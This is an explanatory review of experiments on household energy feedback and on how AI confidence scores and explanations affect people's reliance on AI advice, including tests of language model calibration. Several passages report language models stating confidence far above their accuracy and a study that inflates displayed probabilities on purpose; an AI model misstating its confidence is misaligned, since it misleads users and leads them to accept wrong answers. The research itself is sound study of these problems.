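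A breakdown doesn't necessarily reduce electricity use either. Previous studies have found that people underestimate the consumption of appliances that use a lot of electricity and overestimate that of appliances that use little. For example, someone might think that an appliance using 3 units uses 2.5, and that one using 1 unit uses 1.5. Accurate figures give them reason to use the first less and the second more. In the model, total use is certain to fall if demand for the appliance that uses more electricity responds more strongly to cost. That was plausible in this trial, where demand for dryers appeared to be the most sensitive to price.

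For the same reason, savings are a poor measure of how much people benefit from better information. A household that stops using its dryer spends less but has to hang up its washing. Gerster and colleagues estimate that the breakdown cut annual spending by €48.3 per household but left people only €5.4 better off after subtracting the value of what they gave up. *Disaggregate Consumption Feedback and Energy Conservation* (Gerster, Andor and Goette, 2020), the first version of the paper, reported a benefit of €14 to €15, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the modelling. The model also guarantees some benefit because it assumes that the breakdown replaces false beliefs with true ones, so the estimate is not independent evidence that people made better decisions.

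### Who took part and for how long

The utility invited around 50,000 customers by email, and about 800 (1.6%) were eligible and agreed to take part. Participants needed a smartphone and wireless internet, and could not have solar panels. Technical problems and missing or implausible consumption data reduced the sample to 700. Participants were similar to the German population in age and income, but more of them owned their homes (75% against 44%) and fewer lived alone (11% against 42%).

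The low response limits what we can predict about ordinary customers from the trial. But the email inviting people to the smart-meter study didn't mention appliance breakdowns, so wanting that detail wasn't why these households signed up. Agreeing to have a new meter installed is also a much bigger commitment than opening a page in an app, so the 1.6% response is a poor guide to how many customers would look at a breakdown if they already had the app.

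Gerster and colleagues do not report how often participants opened the app or the appliance page. The 4.8% is an average over all households that had access to the breakdown, including any that never looked at it. If only half of them had looked, and the others had saved nothing extra, the saving among those who looked would have been 9.6%. The paper also includes no measure of trust, so a household might have trusted the estimates, or doubted them and still used them as a rough guide.

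The main results cover the first six months. Households could keep using the app for another three months, but participation fell considerably, and 586 of the 700 households appear in the later data. The estimated extra saving in that period was 1.4% (standard error 1.7 points). Among the 321 households with complete data, it was 3.3% (standard error 2.2), compared with 6.3% in the first six months. The decline could be due to chance, fading interest, the end of the challenges or the season, since people used much less electricity in summer than in winter. The trial is good evidence that a breakdown can hold people's attention and change their behaviour for six months, which is longer than either Californian trial ran. It is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

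### The appliance portal in Austin

Results from other trials are mixed. Gerster and colleagues cite studies in which feedback on energy use in the shower reduced water and electricity use by 10% to 20%. They also cite a trial by Gosnell and colleagues in which an app with a breakdown and social comparisons did better than a basic app and in-home displays, but only among customers of one of two meter installers. Such trials usually changed several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the breakdown.

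A trial in Austin, Texas, appears to contradict the German one. Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Information and Pricing on Residential Electricity Consumption*, randomly assigned 256 homes to five groups. Forty-four homes had access to an online portal that tracked electricity use by appliance, and 57 served as a control group. The other three groups received text messages before 27 hot summer days in 2013 and 2014. Some messages asked people to save electricity or announced that demand would be high, and others warned of a much higher price between 4 and 7 p.m. All the homes had separate meters on their major appliances, so the portal did not need software estimates.

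The portal had no detectable effect. During the peak hours, homes in the portal group used an estimated 0.04 kWh more per hour than expected, with a standard error of 0.08. Relative to the control group's 2.79 kWh per hour, the 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 7%.

This estimate measures something different from the German one. Burkhardt and colleagues wanted to know whether people would cut back at peak times, so they compared the change in use during those hours with the change at other hours and on other days. If the portal had reduced use by 0.1 kWh in every hour of the summer, the reduction would have cancelled out and the estimate would have been zero. Seeing a breakdown of use by appliance could lead people to replace an old freezer, which could produce a steady saving like this. The graphs of average use by hour would also miss such a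 saving, because Burkhardt and colleagues first subtracted each home's own average.

It is also unclear whether the control group had access to the portal. The main text of the 2019 paper states that control homes received no treatment, but a footnote reads "Each participant had access to an online portal" and adds that this was the only treatment for the portal group. If "each participant" includes the control homes, both groups could see the same information, and a result near zero would be unsurprising. The later version, *Field Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Pricing on Residential Electricity Conservation*, by Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle (2023), omits the footnote from its description of the design and does not resolve the question.

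Even if the control homes had no access to the portal, the trial could not separate the effect of the appliance breakdown from that of the totals. Homes with access saw both, because the portal showed each appliance's running cost alongside the home's total use, live consumption and a comparison with neighbours. In the 2023 version of the paper, Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to detect modest effects of information.

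They also suggest that the amount of information on the portal may have overwhelmed people. The other groups' results give this explanation little support, because the text messages without a price were only a sentence or two long and also had no detectable effect on electricity use. Homes that faced the higher price cut their use by 14%, mostly by turning down the air conditioning. People in Austin were evidently able to use less on hot afternoons, but neither the detailed portal nor the short messages gave them enough reason to do so.

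## The income-prediction experiments that set a confidence score against an explanation

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a confidence score with a detailed explanation, in two experiments where people guessed strangers' incomes with help from an AI. They found that a score led people to follow the AI more often when it was likely to be right, while an explanation of each prediction had no detectable effect. Neither display made people's final decisions more accurate. Only nine people saw the explanation, so the case against explanations depends heavily on the larger studies that followed.

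### How the first experiment worked

Participants saw profiles from 1994 US census data and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. A number beside each attribute showed how many in 10 people with that attribute earned more than $50,000, such as 5 for executives and managers. These figures gave participants some of an expert's background knowledge, but participants still had to combine the figures into one judgement.

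The 72 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more, each in four steps:

1. The participant made their own prediction.
2. The screen showed whatever information about the AI their group received.
3. The participant chose either their own prediction or the AI's as the final answer.
4. The screen showed whether the participant and the AI had been right.

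A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

Zhang and colleagues varied three things, which made eight conditions with nine people in each. Half the participants saw a confidence score. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without knowing its answer. Half worked with a version of the AI that ignored marital status, and they knew that they had this information and the AI did not.

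As the confidence score, participants read that the AI's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers checked that these scores were calibrated. They chose eight profiles from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so that participants saw low-confidence predictions as often as high-confidence ones. As a result, the AI was right on 75% of these profiles, compared with 84% of a general test sample. Calibrated scores should produce 75% accuracy here, since that is the average of the five bands' midpoints.

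The experiment had two measures of reliance. *Switching* was the share of disagreements in which a participant gave up their own prediction for the AI's. *Agreement* was the share of all final answers that matched the AI's. Suppose a participant and the AI make the same prediction for 28 of the 40 profiles, and the participant switches on 3 of the other 12. Switching is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, and agreement is (28 + 3) ÷ 40, or about 78%. Switching is the stricter measure because it leaves out cases where the two predictions already matched. For participants who could not see the AI's prediction, switching was the share of all cases that they handed over to the AI.

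### The score changed reliance but not accuracy

Participants who saw the score switched more often overall (p = 0.035), mainly when the AI was more than 80% confident. Between 60% and 80% the score made little difference, and below 60% it seemed to make people switch slightly less. Participants without a score switched about equally often whatever the AI's confidence. The score's effect on switching therefore varied significantly with the AI's confidence (p < 0.001), and its effect on agreement varied in a similar but weaker way (p = 0.005). The score had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction.

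The score therefore improved trust calibration case by case, but the accuracy of final decisions was about the same with and without it.

The likely reason is that, unlike the user in the 100-answer example, participants had no better alternative to the AI's doubtful answers. Working alone, they were right 65% of the time and less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, including the lowest. Participants who kept their own answer because the AI's score was low were therefore usually choosing a slightly less reliable answer. High scores correctly encouraged participants to follow the AI, but they already agreed with it on most of those profiles, so there were few answers to change.

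Zhang and colleagues concluded that a score should help more when people and the AI make different mistakes. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from one version of the AI, but that version was right 83% of the time on the test sample, almost as often as the full version. Knowing marital status therefore gave participants little advantage over the AI, and they relied on both versions about equally.

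### Nine people with a feature attribution

The second experiment used the same task but replaced the confidence score with a feature attribution, a bar chart showing how much each of the eight attributes had pushed the prediction towards a higher or lower income. Nine new participants saw this chart with the AI's prediction. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the prediction alone and one that had seen it with a confidence score.

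People who saw the chart switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did people who saw only the prediction. Overall, the score group switched more than the chart group (p < 0.001) and the prediction-only group (p = 0.011), while the latter two did not differ detectably (p = 0.66). Neither agreement nor final accuracy differed significantly between the three groups, although accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower with the chart.

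These groups are very small. Nine people judging eight profiles in each confidence band make 72 judgements per band, and only their disagreements with the AI count towards switching. If they disagreed on a quarter of the profiles, the figure for each band would rest on 18 choices, and one or two stubborn participants could noticeably change it. The chart group also joined separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to see a chart or a score. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people found the score easier to act on, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the chart.

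The main measure also favoured the confidence score, because it tested whether people switched to the AI's prediction more often when the AI was more confident, and only the group shown the score could see that confidence directly. An explanation chart that exposed the AI's confident mistakes would have done badly on this test but should have improved accuracy, and there was no sign of such an improvement either.

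The results also may not apply to experts making serious decisions, because the participants had no professional knowledge of incomes and only a few cents at stake on each profile. A loan officer who had seen hundreds of such charts might read them differently.

### Why the chart might have revealed doubt, and why people may have missed it

The chart did contain information about the AI's confidence. It used *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among its inputs so that the contributions add up to the model's output:

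model output = starting value + sum of the contributions

The starting value reflects what the model would predict for an average person. Adding the contributions to it gives a total, and the further that total is from zero, the more confident the prediction. If the contributions are measured in log-odds, the probability of a high income is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total).

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
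| Starting value | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Marital status | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Occupation | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Education | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Hours per week | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Probability of a high income | 82% | 52% |

The first prediction is fairly likely to be right, but the second is little better than a coin toss. The two longest bars in favour of a high income are the same in both explanations, and both look like sensible reasons. To notice the difference in confidence, a user has to add up all the bars, including the starting value, and know that a total near zero means the prediction is uncertain.

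Zhang and colleagues suspected that people without training in machine learning would not do this. Participants may have checked only whether the main reasons made sense, which they often did even when the AI was unsure. In two low-confidence examples from the experiment, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, as it would be in many high-confidence cases. Participants may also have found the chart overwhelming or ignored it. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

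Other kinds of explanation might reveal uncertainty more clearly. In an earlier study that the researchers mention, people were better at noticing that a model was unfair when explanations showed which few features, if changed, would reverse a prediction than when they listed every feature's contribution. Those people were judging whole models, so the result is only a hint about how people would judge single predictions.

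### Larger studies of adding an explanation to a score

In the income task, the AI was ten percentage points more accurate than the participants, which left them little room to improve on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each condition had about 100 people, compared with nine in the income experiments.

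Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The study therefore tested whether an explanation adds anything to a confidence score, not which of the two works better alone. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in reviews, and was a short written argument for LSAT questions.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people with the answer and score were right 89% of the time. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the score, because no group saw the answer without it. When participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either.

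The small overall change combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted more of its answers but got no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes obvious and learned to rely on it less.

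Bansal and colleagues also used the confidence score to decide what to explain. When the AI was less sure, the display added evidence for another answer. This made people agree less often with doubtful predictions but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. To correct the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves. Explanations written by a human expert did no better, although participants who saw them were more likely to rate the AI's help as useful. On beer reviews, 70% did, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and score.

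Participants' own accounts suggest that many of them did use the explanations. The researchers analysed 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI. Among those who had an explanation, 42% said they used it, but only 5% said they used it to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlighted words to read the reviews faster. Of all respondents, 22% mentioned using the score. Some had a simple rule, such as accepting any answer above 85%, which is easier to make with a number than with a highlighted sentence.

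The explanations may also have given participants hardly any useful information beyond what they already had. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a re-analysis of the review data, reached this conclusion. Anyone can read a beer review and see that "delicious" is positive, so highlighting the word adds little. The same analysis found that explanations did improve decisions in an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive texts.

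*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found a similar pattern in a harder visual task, in which 1,200 participants identified biological species in images. AI assistance made them more accurate, but those who saw explanations repeated the AI's predictions more often, even when the predictions were wrong.

### Whether the effect depends on how much people like to think

Users who enjoy working through detail might gain more from an explanation. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition* and measure it by asking people how well statements about effortful thinking describe them. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) re-analysed two experiments, on loan approvals and job applications, with 242 participants in total. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Some participants got a feature attribution for the case at hand, and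 others got a description of more general rules or of the model's overall behaviour.

When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people would decide correctly. Feature attributions raised those odds by 46% compared with the more general explanations. Confidence therefore had the larger effect. The study had no group without an explanation, so we cannot tell from it whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

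The results were less expected when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People with a low need for cognition copied the wrong answer 11% of the time after a feature attribution and 28% of the time after a general explanation. People with a high need for cognition showed the reverse pattern, copying it 24% of the time after a feature attribution and 17% after a general explanation. Cau and Spano suggest that this second group may have used the extra detail to convince themselves that the AI was right.

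This result needs to be replicated before designers act on it. It comes from only 133 decisions and just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.041). The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper's table of regression coefficients implies much higher rates of copying in the job task, falling from 81% to 62% among people with a low need for cognition and rising from 67% to 80% among the others.

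### What the meta-analyses found

Combining many experiments can reveal effects too small to detect in any one of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Its measure, *Hedges' g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

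The overall average was −0.23. People with an AI usually did better than people alone, but not as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The next table gives the averages for experiments with and without each kind of information, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Information | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
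| AI's confidence | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a statistically significant difference. The estimates favour confidence scores, but the intervals overlap widely. Experiments that showed a score may also have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Human-AI combinations gained when people were more accurate than the AI (0.46) and lost when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). This fits the income experiments, where participants had little to contribute on the cases that were hard for the AI.

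A newer meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), isolates the effect of explanations better because it compares groups within the same experiments. It pooled results from 7,706 people who received AI advice with or without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about 0.9 points.

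Even this gain may be overstated. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar examples and explanations of what would change the prediction. The analysis covered decisions that were either right or wrong, and it measured accuracy, so an explanation that led people to accept more right answers and equally many more wrong ones would show no effect.

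These results may be weak partly because people rarely get a chance to learn how useful an explanation is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the average was 0.30, though its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

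This comparison cannot show that feedback caused the difference, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Feedback alone is also not enough. Zhang et al. and Bansal et al. both told participants after each case whether they had been right, and explanations still brought no detectable gain.

### A task in which explanations did better than probabilities

Explanations can help a great deal on some tasks even when their average effect is close to zero. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students on visual puzzles and LSAT questions and found opposite results for explanations on the two tasks.

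In the first study, 27 students tried to work out the missing pictures in a set of patterns. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then barely changed with the explanation (48.8%). Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations seem to have made the students more confident but not more accurate. However, no group answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from extra time to think.

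A second puzzle study assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. The four groups with AI help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for students working alone. Adding explanations or probabilities for each possible answer made no significant difference compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Students shown probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, and those shown written explanations corrected 16.2%, but the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

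On LSAT questions, explanations from a language model did much better than probabilities. Each of 80 students answered ten questions, and the AI had answered six of the ten correctly.

| What students saw | Followed correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
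| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike most explanations in the earlier experiments, these helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. The students also scored higher than the AI's 60%. One reason may be that Cohen and colleagues had asked the language model, ChatGPT-5, to comment briefly on every answer choice, including those it rejected, which could have helped students work through the question themselves. It may also have helped that the questions and explanations were both in words, whereas students had to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

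The result is strong for such small groups, but it does not fairly compare an explanation with a good confidence score. ChatGPT-5 simply stated its probabilities when asked, and it often gave very high ones to wrong answers, so students who saw them could not reliably use them to spot mistakes.

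## What users do when the confidence score is wrong

The scores in the income-prediction experiments matched the AI's accuracy, and they helped people decide when to follow the AI. Many real scores are less accurate. When researchers showed people misleading scores, most believed them and made worse decisions. People who found out that the scores were wrong often lost trust in the AI's answers too.

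### How an overconfident score causes overreliance

In the 100-answer example, the AI is right on 57 of 60 safer answers and 23 of 40 doubtful ones. The user is right 70% of the time without the AI, so they follow it whenever its score is above 70%. The next table keeps the AI's answers the same and changes only the scores.

| | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 60 safer answers | 95% | 98% | 65% |
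| Score on the 40 doubtful answers | 57.5% | 85% | 40% |
| AI answers the user follows | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong AI answers the user accepts | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| User's right answers in total | 85 | 80 | 70 |

The user's rule is reasonable, but a user who follows it accepts all 20 of the AI's errors when the score is overconfident and rejects all of the AI's help when the score is underconfident.

All three sets of scores rank the safer answers above the doubtful ones, so their discrimination is the same. A user who learned that 85% really meant 57.5% could follow only the answers marked 98% and get 85 right again. If the AI gave every answer 98%, no rule based on the score would help, because the score would no longer separate safer answers from doubtful ones.

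### Misleading confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

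Every participant saw all 20 puzzles. On eight, the confidence label was well calibrated, with the AI either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven, the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had the moderate label.

| Measure | Calibrated labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
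| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Odds ratio for accepting wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds ratio for rejecting right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people responded well to the advice, for example by adopting a right answer or overriding a wrong one. The first odds ratio covers people who were right before they saw wrong advice, and the second covers people who were wrong before they saw right advice. A value of 1 means that people followed the wrong advice, or rejected the right advice, as often as they didn't. Misleading labels increased both mistakes, but people more often rejected right advice because the AI seemed unsure of it.

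Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 versus 1.87). Whether the AI's confidence was justified affected these ratings much less. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when a confidence label was wrong, but this small difference could also have arisen if the well-calibrated puzzles included more high-confidence advice.

The experiment is strong evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it probably exaggerates the harm a typical inaccurate score would do. The misleading labels were high when the AI was wrong or low when it was right, which is a worse error than a score that is only somewhat too high or too low. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the 18-point difference in accuracy gains may come from differences in puzzle difficulty. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label,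 the label was a good guide on eight and a bad one on seven, which made it almost useless. Participants would have done better to ignore the labels and always follow the AI, which was right half the time, but they had no way of knowing that.

### Whether people notice a wrong score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a milder error in the confidence score. They asked 126 people to identify photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. Participants practised on ten photos, answered a survey and then judged 30 more.

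In the survey, only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI recognized that its scores were too high, and 29% of the group with the underconfident AI recognized that they were too low. Random guessing among the three options would have been right slightly more often. Participants had little basis for judging the scores because they never learned which answers were right. The groups also reported similar levels of trust in the AI.

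The wrong scores nevertheless affected users' decisions. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points in the well-calibrated group, 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group. An average error of ten points in the score therefore reduced the benefit of the AI by about 40%. The overconfident AI increased overreliance and the underconfident AI increased underreliance.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people and told them at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also saw the right answer after each practice photo and, at the end of the practice, how accurate they and the AI had been. About three-quarters of those shown inaccurate confidence scores now identified the problem.

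Warning people that the AI's confidence scores were wrong did not make their decisions more accurate. People warned that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer wrong answers than those in the first experiment but rejected more right ones, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not detectably different from the earlier 7.2. People who learned that the AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than the unwarned group had, although they had good reason to rely on it more. Their accuracy gain was about the same as that group's (7.0 points against 6.5).

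Participants seem to have taken the warning as general criticism of the AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people may judge a machine as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The warning was also hard to apply because it gave the direction of the error but no corrected scores, and its example described a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Correcting the score would spare users from having to adjust it themselves.

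### Trust after a few confident errors

People who regularly find out whether the AI was right can lose trust in its scores without being warned about them. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

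In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time. Its right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong answers had scores between 20% and 55%. Another group saw ten similar questions, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 more questions like the first ten. This group bet 5 cents on average, and the control group bet 7. Someone who was sure the AI was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents, so the bets measured how much people trusted the score, not how often they believed the AI.

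Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements right up to question 40 | Judgements right after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people eventually relearned how to read the score and judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still trusted the score less and placed smaller bets. This caution was reasonable just after the errors, when a third of the answers they had seen were wrong despite a high confidence score. It became less justified as the scores remained accurate. A single error had no statistically significant effect on people's bets.

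Right answers with very low scores damaged trust less than confident errors did, but they still reduced later winnings. Users won 4.2 cents per question after these answers, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group. Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other.

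The average session lasted less than seven minutes, so the slow recovery took place over dozens of questions in one sitting. The experiment cannot show whether people would still be wary the next day.

### When better calibration changes little

Correcting a score does not always change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 people how likely they were to approve a loan after seeing a repayment forecast. Recalibrating the forecasts cut their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. The recalibration had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the forecasts or how closely their decisions followed them.

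One reason may be that the original forecasts were only slightly wrong. The recalibration method also never reversed their order, so if one day had a higher chance of rain than another before the correction, it never had a lower chance afterwards. The study measured behaviour by the correlation between forecasts and decisions, which would also miss some harm. If every forecast rose by ten points and everyone became correspondingly more willing to cancel, the correlation would stay the same. The study therefore does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that inflated scores cause overreliance.

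Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated probabilities for how people perceive them. They used a formula from prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the displayed probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the study's value of 0.71, a displayed 90% feels like 79% and a displayed 10% feels like 17%. The researchers reversed this distortion, so an event with a true probability of about 80% would appear as 90%.

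Such a score is miscalibrated on purpose. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou similarly found in 2022 that people could make more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. But Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the 2022 study did not examine effects over time, and users who discover the exaggeration may stop trusting the score. Nizri and colleagues' result shows only that people followed the forecasts more closely, not that they made better decisions.

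### How well language models know when they are wrong

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions, such as LSAT logic problems, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

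Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, so that only the difficulty varied. They checked these probabilities against official US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 across all ranges, compared with 0.150.

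Difficulty also helps explain why the models on the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had calibration errors of 34 to 89 points in August 2025. The exam's 2,500 questions were chosen partly because leading models had failed them, so these errors are a poor guide to everyday use.

Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that no model could reasonably know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors heavily:

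Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than guessing, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure calibration alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but it virtually tied for the best Brier score.

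Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, compared two leading models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each model every question three times. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of at least 90%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Users could not have corrected for this by setting a higher threshold, because right and wrong answers had nearly the same scores.

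Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. It gave 97 answers a score of at least 90%, with an average score of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. Of the 20 answers it scored between 80% and 89%, only 65% were right, so a slightly lower score was a useful warning. The test was small, and its automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, which may have exaggerated the overconfidence. Both companies have since released newer models.

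*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence matched the accuracy signal substantially reduced calibration error. A designer with access to a model's internals may therefore be able to display a better confidence score than the one the model states.

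### Why guessing less is not the same as being calibrated

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, created the AA-Omniscience benchmark to penalize models for guessing when they could have admitted that they did not know. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

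hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In late 2026, leading models had very different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) at 4%. It listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) at 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This rate does not measure whether a stated confidence score is accurate. Suppose each of two models receives 100 questions:

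| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 6 |
| Refusals | 0 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 10% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 90% | 87% |
| Stated confidence in each answer | 90% | 99% |

When a model declines some questions, users see fewer wrong answers, but they still need an accurate confidence score to decide which of the remaining answers to check. Model B usually declines questions it can't answer correctly, but its scores are too high for the answers it does give. Model A's score is calibrated, although it never declines a question.

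## How the wording and sources of chatbot answers change users' confidence

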